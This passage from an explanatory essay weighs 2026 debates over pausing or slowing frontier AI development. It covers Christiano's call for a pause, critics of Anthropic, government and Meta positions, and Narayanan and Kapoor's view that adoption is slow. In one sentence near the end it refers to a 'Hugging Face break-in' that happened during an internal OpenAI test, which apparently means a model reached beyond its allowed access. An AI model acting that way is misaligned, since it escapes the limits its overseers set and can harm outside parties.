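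Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, goes further and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Speaking for himself, he sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timescale an outlier even among people who fear catastrophe from AI, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Mowshowitz recommends plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

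Some critics doubt that Anthropic means what it says. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had said, more conditionally, that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes this passage and replies that Anthropic understates how hard the technology will be to control.

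Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, contrasted Anthropic's warnings with its actions, including agreeing deals for $500 billion of computing power and dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions that were consistent with the warnings, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

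The two lists show why a voluntary slowdown is hard to trust, though not whether safeguards need more time. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and its competitors cannot easily tell whether it has slowed down. Outside evaluators could help them check. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. But Mother Jones points out that companies still decide how much access to give, which falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

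Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. But it also asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6, and had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of security concerns. In practice, it accepts delays to particular models while rejecting a general slowdown.

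Mark Zuckerberg took a similar position in September. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this view. However, a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying releases does little to slow the feedback that shortens the warning time.

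Slowing down also has safety drawbacks. OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. A pause by everyone would delay those tools too, and one by only the careful companies could leave defenders worse off.

### Slow adoption and the time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time than these debates suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and safety rules slow it further in fields such as medicine. A jump in what models can do would therefore not cause an equal jump in their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better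 able to absorb and recover from harm than try to stop the technology from spreading.

Bengio and colleagues worry more about the pace of AI, but they agree that people need time to work AI into their jobs and that real problems are more complicated than test questions. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on most employment and economic output, even if AI's abilities grow abruptly.

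Slow adoption offers much less protection in the three cases. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, so no customer had to adopt anything first. Anthropic's researchers can use a new model months before the public gets it. Attackers can also act without the reorganisation that a hospital or a bank would need to adopt AI.

Defenders, however, depend on adoption. OpenAI's remedies were largely familiar, such as isolating risky work, restricting access and watching for misuse, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. But an organisation that takes years to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it, which would delay the safeguard without delaying the attack.
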